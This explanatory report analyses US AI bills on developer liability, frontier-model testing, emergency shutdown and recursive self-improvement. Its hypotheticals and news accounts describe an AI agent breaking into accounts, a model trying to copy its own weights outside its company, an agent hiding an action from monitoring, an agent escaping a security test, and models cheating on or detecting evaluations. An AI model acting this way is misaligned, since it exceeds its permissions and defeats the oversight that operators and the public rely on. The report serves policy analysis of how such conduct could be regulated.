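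The *AI LEAD Act* would let an injured person sue a developer on several grounds, including failure to take reasonable care in design. The caterer would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. One such design might require a person's approval before the agent logs in to an unfamiliar account. The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors," so the developer could not defend itself just by arguing that nobody had designed the agent to guess passwords. A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. This would help people who cannot inspect a model.

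She could also sue over inadequate warnings or a broken promise, for instance if the developer had advertised that its agent never enters an account without permission. Only a warning to the planning company could have helped, since the caterer did not know the agent existed. Developers do not have to warn about obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to users under 18.

The bill also makes a developer strictly liable for a product in a defective and "unreasonably dangerous" condition, even if the developer "exercised all possible care." Liability extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would weaken the kind of defense OpenAI raised against the Raines. But the bill does not define a defective condition. If judges decide that the caterer must still identify a safer design, strict liability may add little to her negligence claim. She could avoid that requirement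 if the design was "manifestly unreasonable." *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, points out that the bill leaves that term undefined too.

Businesses that use AI get considerable protection. The planning company would normally be liable only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. Asking it to book a caterer is neither, so a judge would have to dismiss the company from the case on request, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the planning company could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. Foreign developers would have to name a US resident to receive legal papers, but if one ignored that duty, a business that used its model would be taking on some of its legal risk.

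Contracts could not waive the rights the bill creates. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. The bill does not list companies among those who may sue, although the heading of its main liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer." The caterer, who is self-employed, could sue for her financial loss, which the bill expressly counts as harm. If she had incorporated her business, the developer could argue that the loss was her company's, which had no right to sue.

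Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Time before a victim turned 18 would not count. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier injuries. That would help families whose children have already died, but *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that it raises concerns about fairness and due process. A court might object to making companies pay for conduct that was lawful at the time, though much of the bill restates duties that many states already impose.

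Durbin leaves the Senate in January, so someone else has to reintroduce the bill. Hawley, the only other sponsor named on the original text, can do that, but as a member of the minority he cannot schedule a committee vote and would need a Democratic partner. Blumenthal and Murphy, who have already worked with him on AI bills, would be natural choices.

### Trahan's draft and the Hawley–Murphy bill

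Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Members circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. After the election, Trahan's deputy chief of staff told Reuters that she would pursue legislation making clear that companies can be held responsible when AI systems act in harmful ways.

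The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The caterer is a third party because she neither bought the agent nor used it. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The caterer would still have to show that the agent caused her loss and how large it was, but she would not have to prove that the developer had trained or tested its model carelessly, which would save her a great deal of money on expert witnesses.

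A developer could fairly object that it did not choose which accounts the agent could reach or how closely anyone supervised it. Trahan can address this objection in the final bill by dividing the cost of harm between developers and the businesses that deploy the agents. If developers always pay the full cost, those businesses have less reason to supervise the agents they use.

Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Americans want a clear answer about who is responsible when an AI agent harms someone on its own initiative. But the legislation she wants most immediately is an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, her testing bill, so liability may come later in her plans. She will also need the Judiciary Committee's cooperation, because most liability bills go through that committee and she sits on Energy and Commerce.

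Hawley and Murphy have a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that it would make developers and operators liable under both civil and criminal law. When Hawley announced the plan, he spoke of holding developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Stanciuc instead describes the bill as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The caterer would have a much better chance under that standard, especially if the developer had seen earlier break-ins during testing.

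At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would forbid developers from arguing in their defense that an AI model "acted on its own." The bill would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the AI model substantially and unforeseeably, and would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

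### Proposals to limit liability

Some Republicans want to protect developers. A bill by Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming would limit their liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their tools, unless the developer was reckless or engaged in willful misconduct. Her office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained people are in charge, NBC News reported. The bill would not affect the caterer's claim, because an event planner is not a licensed professional. But if an accountant's AI agent had erased the caterer's tax records, she might have had to recover the money from the accountant rather than the developer. Lummis, too, is leaving the Senate in January, so her bill needs a new sponsor.

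In its framework for federal legislation, the White House proposes protecting developers when a third party misuses their tools and warns Congress against open-ended liability, according to a summary in The Fulcrum. That protection makes sense if a criminal tricks an agent into stealing. It would help the developer less in the caterer's case, because the employee gave the agent an innocent instruction. A court could still have to decide whether the planning company misused the agent by leaving it unsupervised.

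Republicans disagree among themselves on AI liability. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft by Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, would require developers and deployers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would also end Section 230, PYMNTS reported. The draft's duty of care is closer to the Democratic bills than to the White House framework.

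Pearson (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes shielding the end users of AI from negligence claims because models are complex and change unpredictably. This would protect an employee who asked an AI agent to make a booking. It could also protect a user who saw the agent behaving badly and let it continue, so a legislature would probably want an exception for users who know about a danger.

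### Incentives, insurance and small developers

The main economic argument for liability is that companies take more care when they pay for the harm they cause. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million businesses use an AI agent and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an incident causing $80,000 of harm. The expected harm is $800,000 a year. An approval step that costs $500,000 a year and prevents three-quarters of the incidents would prevent $600,000 of harm, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent by Hand's test.

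The remaining incidents would still cost $200,000 a year. If the only further precaution costs $300,000, a careful developer will not adopt it under either rule. The victims bear the $200,000 under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability. Strict liability also lets the developer profit from finding a cheaper precaution, even one that no judge or expert witness has heard of. This advantage could be large because developers know far more about their models than courts do. However, a developer may withdraw a useful agent if it has to pay for every loss but receives only part of the benefit in subscription fees.

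Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company with $10 billion in assets cannot pay for $100 billion of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. This is one reason to combine liability with testing requirements that apply before anyone gets hurt. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI argued that existing law would help but could leave victims uncompensated and do too little to deter criminal misuse.

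Insurance can make sure there is money to pay for harm, and insurers can require precautions in return for a lower premium. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and AI agents have been in wide use for only a short time. US insurers can now use standard policy wording to exclude harm from generative AI. None of the main liability proposals would help the caterer much if she won a judgment against a small developer with no insurance or savings.

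The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for small developers. One lawsuit could bankrupt a startup, while a large company can spread the cost over millions of customers. The bill's definition of an AI system could cover a simple sales-forecasting program as well as a frontier model, and a startup that adapts someone else's model could count as a developer. However, many more small businesses use AI than build it, and the bill would usually have those that use it dismissed from the lawsuit. Congress could reduce the burden on small developers by applying strict liability only to frontier models or to agents that can act outside their users' own accounts, but some people harmed by small developers' systems would then get no compensation.

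### State law and the case for enforcing existing rules

The AI LEAD Act would set a federal minimum, overriding state law only where the two conflict and letting states give victims stronger protection. The alternative is a ceiling, which would bar states from going further. Companies prefer a ceiling because it gives them one set of rules, and the administration also wants a single national standard. But companies have operated under differing state rules on cars and medicines for decades, so variation alone is a weak reason to remove state protections. If Congress set a ceiling and judges then read the federal law narrowly, victims could be worse off than they are today.

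*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, argues for using existing laws. It describes mass panic as "the most hostile setting for sound public policy." Enforcing current law needs no Senate votes and no signature from Trump. Ohm asked for strict liability, but he also said that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and state law on negligence and defective products could already be used. He praised judge-made law as flexible enough to handle new situations.

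This approach works best where the harm is familiar. The Garcia case, for example, survived a motion to dismiss without any new statute. The approach would help the caterer less, because state law, though flexible, restricts claims for purely financial loss. The Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for misleading claims about its agent, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision removed the commission's most direct way to recover money for victims. The commission's current leaders are Trump appointees, so Democrats cannot direct its enforcement.

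Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agrees with the *Prospect* that existing law is the better tool. He told Congress in September that safety depends on making sure "creators are liable for what they build and generate," and Democrats could present a liability bill as a way to do that. The administration would find strict liability harder to accept, because developers would have to pay even when they had been careful.

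## The FRONTIER Act: outside testing of the most capable models

Unlike lawsuits, which come only after the harm, the FRONTIER Act is meant to catch dangerous models early by making the largest developers open their safety work to outside experts. Lori Trahan wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sits with her on the Energy and Commerce Committee. They introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan is now rewriting it for a Democratic Congress.

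### The June draft and the dispute over it

The bill began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the two released on June 4. The draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, and its rules for frontier developers borrowed from California and New York law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to third-party audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also lists whistleblower protections.

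Most of the opposition concerned preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan had drawn criticism for this even before she published it. Hours after the release, the House Democratic AI commission announced that it could not support a draft that "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, opposed the preemption, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety.

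Ted Lieu, one of the commission's three leaders, agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but told reporters that "you have to build a consensus" first. He added that the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the commission was preparing its own framework for Hakeem Jeffries, so the two sides were probably also competing over who would write the party's AI bill. Trahan also faced complaints from progressives at home in Massachusetts. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) interpreted these as a warning to other liberals who compromise with Republicans on AI.

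Republicans were also divided over the draft. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but wanted the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee to write the AI bill. Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the bill. They kept the parts that the Commerce Department would run, narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing rules. The new text omits the whistleblower protections. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised bill, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

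Three Democrats and three Republicans sponsored the bill, H.R. 9925, which went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, soon wanted to add rules on containing AI models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By October, though, some Democrats feared that Republicans would rush through a bill of their choosing after the election, possibly this one (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

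### Whom the July bill covers

The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. California uses the same figure. A developer's duties grow with its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Developer | Three-year revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
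|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

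The safety plans deal only with catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have provided help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The caterer's $80,000 loss to an AI agent is far below this threshold, and so is the harm a chatbot does to teenagers one at a time, regardless of the total number harmed.

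Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department. The term covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work), loss of control over a model, and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows that the risk of catastrophe is materially higher. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

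The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power and money but could not lower them. That is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a developer trained a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### Who does the testing

A large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety plan, so a weak plan would pass if the company followed it. For the very large developers, the bill therefore adds an "independent verification organization," which judges whether the plan and the company's other precautions are good enough.

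An organization that wants a license must propose its own testing methods, since the bill prescribes none, and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Commerce Department decides whether the methods are adequate. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that supports this approach, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules would not work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He wants verifiers to compete.

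Verifiers apply a loose standard. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. That is 100 expected deaths, so a verifier who believed that the model's medical research would save 1,000 lives could approve it. Many people would refuse that trade, and the estimates of deaths and lives saved would both be guesses.

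A verifier would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and security. These rules would apply to models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

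The bill does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, and it sets no specific penalty for rejecting a verifier's advice. Companies could be fined up to $1 million a day for failures such as denying a verifier access, missing a report or breaking their own safety plans. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could sue to collect the fines.

The government could stop a model only if the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, with fines of up to $10 million a day and prison terms of up to ten years for willful violations. The president could not restrict a frontier model over such a risk in any other way.

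### Trahan's update

Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, as a category of catastrophic risk. It also makes the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

On December 1 Trahan described three further changes. Evaluators would get "embedded access" to the largest AI companies, which probably means working inside them instead of visiting for each report. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model if a developer failed to adequately reduce catastrophic risk. She called the safety requirements in the July bill "table stakes," although she had once thought they were the best a Republican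 Congress would accept.

These are still intentions, because the July bill expires on January 3 and the details will depend on the text Trahan introduces in the new Congress. It will matter a lot whether evaluators can choose what to examine, how serious a near miss has to be to count, and who in the government can order a pause.

### One model under both versions

A hypothetical company called Alder has $12 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over the past three years, which makes it a very large developer. It has trained a new model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and begins using it internally in January to write software. Under the July bill, Alder has already published a safety plan and must send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

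In February the model, working on a routine task, tries to copy its own weights to a rented server outside the company, but a network filter blocks the transfer. Because no weights left, nobody was hurt, and the model did not hide what it was doing, Alder's lawyers can argue that this was not a critical safety incident. Alder does not report the attempt within 72 hours, though it may mention it in the next summary.

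Alder releases the model in March. The company must publish a report giving the results of its risk assessments and the extent of any outside testing, but it does not need permission to release the model.

In June the verifier finds the February attempt in Alder's records and recommends cutting off the model's internet access during internal work. Alder thinks this would slow its engineers and offers to monitor the model more closely instead, which the verifier finds inadequate. Customers and reporters can read a redacted version of the report in July, which may embarrass Alder into giving way. The Commerce Department can order another assessment. If Alder's plan falls short of the federal minimum, the US attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in can sue for fines. To stop the model, though, the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe is present or impending, which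 is hard to argue from a blocked transfer five months earlier.

Under the update, an evaluator working inside Alder could learn of the attempt in February, and Alder would have to report it as a near miss. The government could then order Alder to disconnect or pause the model before the March release. As Trahan describes the power, nobody would have to show that disaster was imminent. If Alder was also using the model to design its successor, evaluators would have to consider that as a risk in itself.

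The update would therefore let the government overrule Alder, whereas under July's version Alder can overrule its verifier unless there is an emergency. The public would be better protected if officials judge well, but Alder would lose months of sales if they are too cautious.

### Three state laws and what would be left of them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans. Frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. California fines companies up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three to require yearly independent safety audits, according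 to DLA Piper.

The July bill combines New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with Illinois's yearly audits, and adds licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Some of the industry accepts this general direction. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* urges Congress to build a national law on what the three states' laws have in common. A company that already has to follow all three gives up little by supporting a federal version, and it gains a single set of rules if Congress also overrides the state laws.

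The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. This preemption is narrower than the June draft's, which would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data. That law would probably survive under this bill, and states could still protect children, consumers and privacy. But the preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

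The bill's effect on laws already in force is also unclear. Their main requirements are in the three areas, but a judge might decide that an obligation from 2025 is not "new." States could keep "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that do not single out AI developers. Experts disagree about what that phrase covers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*.

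Timing is a more practical problem. Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but the federal safety plans and audits would not be due for a year, and verification would take longer. If the bill passed in March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until about September to write its licensing rules. If it licensed the first verifier that month, the largest developers would have until September 2028 to hire one, and the first report could arrive as late as March 2029, after Trump has left office. If the department never licensed anyone, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin. In the meantime, Illinois might have to stop enforcing its own audit requirement.

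Preemption would also protect companies that the federal rules do not cover. It would apply to anyone who builds an AI model, so a state could not require a smaller developer whose model is below the federal threshold to disclose catastrophic risks.

The sponsors mainly argue that one national standard makes more sense than fifty because a model released in California is available in every state. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, praised the bill's uniform rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. States would keep a role in enforcement, but a lawsuit by the US attorney general would pause a state's case over the same violations. A cautious administration could therefore block a state's strong case by filing a weak one itself.

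Trahan's floor would remove most of these problems. It matters most in California, where a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called in November for independent monitors inside AI companies and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Hashim and colleagues reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start on its recommendations in January. The July bill would probably have blocked the monitors. However, many Republicans and companies hope a federal AI law will preempt state laws. A bill without preemption may please more Democrats but be less likely to win the votes of four Republican senators.

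### Whether the evaluators would be independent

Under the July bill, developers choose and pay the organizations that evaluate them. An evaluator that depends on a few large customers has a reason to be lenient, especially if a customer can hire a rival next year. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill would require companies to keep assessment reports and the material behind them for five years, but not a running record of safety decisions, a requirement Congress could easily add.

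*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly asks whether Anthropic's own approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight. The bill has an advantage over any voluntary arrangement because evaluators would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to disclose any material limits on what they saw.

The Commerce Department could license only organizations that show they are independent of the AI industry. It would have to revoke an organization's license if models it verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the organizations a reason to report problems. Lawsuits are less of a threat, because the bill protects the organizations from almost all suits over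 a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

Without that protection, few organizations might take the job, since one bad judgment could bankrupt them. But with the protection, Freedman's hope for verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would depend almost entirely on how strictly the Commerce Department handles licenses. A simple improvement would be for the department to assign the verifiers and bill the companies for the work, so that companies could not shop for a lenient verifier.

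### CAISI's capacity

CAISI, now officially CAISSI, already tests AI models, but developers take part voluntarily. Its evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The July bill gives the new duties to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. It does not mention CAISI, but the Under Secretary would probably rely on CAISI's experts. The office would have 180 days to write rules on safety plans and licensing. It would then have to review incident reports, summaries of internal use and verifiers' findings from every covered company. The bill authorizes no money for this work, and it lets the department charge large developers a fee only to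 cover the cost of registering them.

Because companies would pay for verification, the government would not need to do most of the testing itself. It would still need people who can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, and AI companies pay such people far more than a federal agency can. Trahan seems to accept this, writing that an oversight system is "only as strong as the people and tools behind it." Democrats can address the staffing problem through the yearly funding bills.

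Even with more money, CAISI would still be open to political control. Its listed tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and an agency that promotes an industry is poorly placed to police it. The president can also fire the Secretary, who decides whether to suspend a model. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, called during his campaign for an independent agency instead. The White House would have less influence over such an agency, but it would take longer to set up and would be harder for Trump to accept.

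### What testing can miss

A test can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, but a clean result is weaker evidence that it is not, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or given the model the right tools. Rare failures are especially hard to find. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At a million uses a day, that would be about 300 failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

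Models can also cheat on tests. An agent asked to break into a practice system might look up the solution online, which would make it seem more skilled than it is. The government's own testers at CAISI have an article on their research blog about cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

Testing is still useful despite these limits, because an evaluator can find a serious flaw before release even if others remain. But a passed test should not be treated as proof of safety. The limits are also an argument for Trahan's changes. Near misses show how a model behaves in real work, where there is no test for it to detect, and an evaluator inside the company can examine how engineers respond to them. The July bill already goes beyond tests by requiring verifiers to examine a company's management and monitoring.

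### A forecast for early 2027

On November 4, the day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expects tough safety standards, narrower preemption, and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. The approval requirement would go beyond the July bill, under which Alder could release its model without approval.

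Hashim reasons that Democrats need only four Republican senators, that the defeat has made Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that groups funded by the AI industry did badly in the election. He also thinks companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028, and that Trump may sign a bill he would once have refused. He acknowledges that none of this is certain.

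The arithmetic on Senate seats has held up, but the forecast also requires committees to organize, Trahan and Lieu's commission to agree on a text, and Democrats to settle how much preemption to offer, all in a short time. Two weeks after the forecast, Hashim was more guarded. He wrote that if only a handful of months remained before AI could improve itself, the prospects for federal legislation looked "grim," though the revised FRONTIER Act "might have a shot."

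## Proposals for emergency shutdown and a ban on self-improving AI

Ted Lieu has a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security the legal power to shut down a dangerous AI model. The bill is fully written and has a Republican cosponsor. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organized left wing of the House Democrats, wants to act earlier by banning recursive self-improvement. His ban would be narrower than the ban on superintelligence already before Congress, but so far it is only a stated priority.

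### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could still pass it this session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it expires on January 3, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post.

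The House text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It covers only companies that run such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all users or only certain accounts, and shut the system down completely. Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rule requiring this.

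The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and cases in which a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The last category is a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm required.

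This is a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk," but the incident must already have happened. If testers showed that a model could black out a city, Homeland Security could not use this power until the model did something that counted as an incident. The two bills may also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would bar the president from imposing any other restriction over such a risk.

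### How an order would work

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer in the FRONTIER Act example, sells a model that earned $4 billion in 2027. In February 2028 an agent running on it changes a safety setting at a power company and deletes the record of the change. Because the agent hid an action from a monitoring system, Alder has 15 days to report the incident, even if no one loses power.

Homeland Security could order Alder to stop serving power companies but not its other customers. Alder would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn affected customers and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check that Alder had complied, for example by inspecting its premises, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

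Alder would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't answer within five days. Alder would have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying the order could cost Alder $20 million a day, nearly twice what it earns from the model. A company earning $100 million a day might find that bearable, but the department could also ask the attorney general to sue.

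The bill has some gaps that Lieu could fix. Its 15-day deadline for reporting an emergency is long compared with the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Read literally, if a shutdown switch failed when the government needed it, the company would not be in violation as long as it repaired the switch within that time. And a model that Alder released in March 2028 would have no revenue from 2027, so the bill might not cover it until January 2029. Homeland Security could close that last gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

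### The case for a switch, and its limits

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) finds the OpenAI incident more worrying because the agent was only trying to finish its task. He writes that if he gave his son $4 for milk and it cost $5, his son would come home without milk rather than rob a bank. An AI agent may lack that common sense, and Lieu expects adequate guardrails to become harder to build as models improve.

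Rep. Ted Lieu's argument about procedure is more persuasive. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Lieu objects that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a shutdown. If the government is going to shut down models anyway, a law written in advance is better for the companies too, since it gives them deadlines and a route to court. Lieu's office also published a commercial argument from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who expects developers with good controls to release products faster and win customers from those without them.

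*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that the government could abuse this power and shut down AI "on a whim." The required finding makes that an exaggeration, but many ordinary malfunctions could be described as an unintended goal, and a company would lose business while it appealed. Lieu writes that the government would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort, but the bill asks for a proportionate response without requiring officials to try a milder one first. Lieu also cites polling in which 86 percent of voters want companies to be able to shut down their systems. That does not show that as many would trust a cabinet secretary to give the order.

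The bill probably would not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing," and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. For the same reason, it would not cover Alder's model in the earlier example, which tried to copy itself during internal use. Extending the bill to internal use would be the most important change.

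A switch also works only if the company controls every copy of the model. Rep. Ted Lieu spoke of "advanced closed-weight models," which developers keep on servers they control, in a CNBC interview that his office summarized in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can run it, and no order to the developer will stop them. Nor will an order stop a copy that a thief, or the model itself, has moved to a server abroad. Inspectors could confirm that Alder's servers had stopped, but they could not rule out other copies.

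### What a ban on self-improvement would have to define

In November the magazine *Reason* reported that Casar had called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The hard part will be defining what companies may not do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." A law based on that definition would be fairly clear, but it would apply only once AI development was fully automated. A company could also avoid it by keeping one engineer to approve the AI's decisions.

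Congress could instead limit how much of the work AI does, but a strict limit would outlaw the way leading companies now work. As of June, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programming takes 40 percent of the time needed to develop a model and AI does it ten times faster. The project then takes 64 percent as long, so progress is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if programming were instant, progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to speed up other work too, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

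A third approach would limit the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold based on pace, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI, as opposed to more computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the increase. A legislator could copy this threshold into a bill, but someone would have to measure the pace reliably.

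### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has made the best public attempt at that measurement. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

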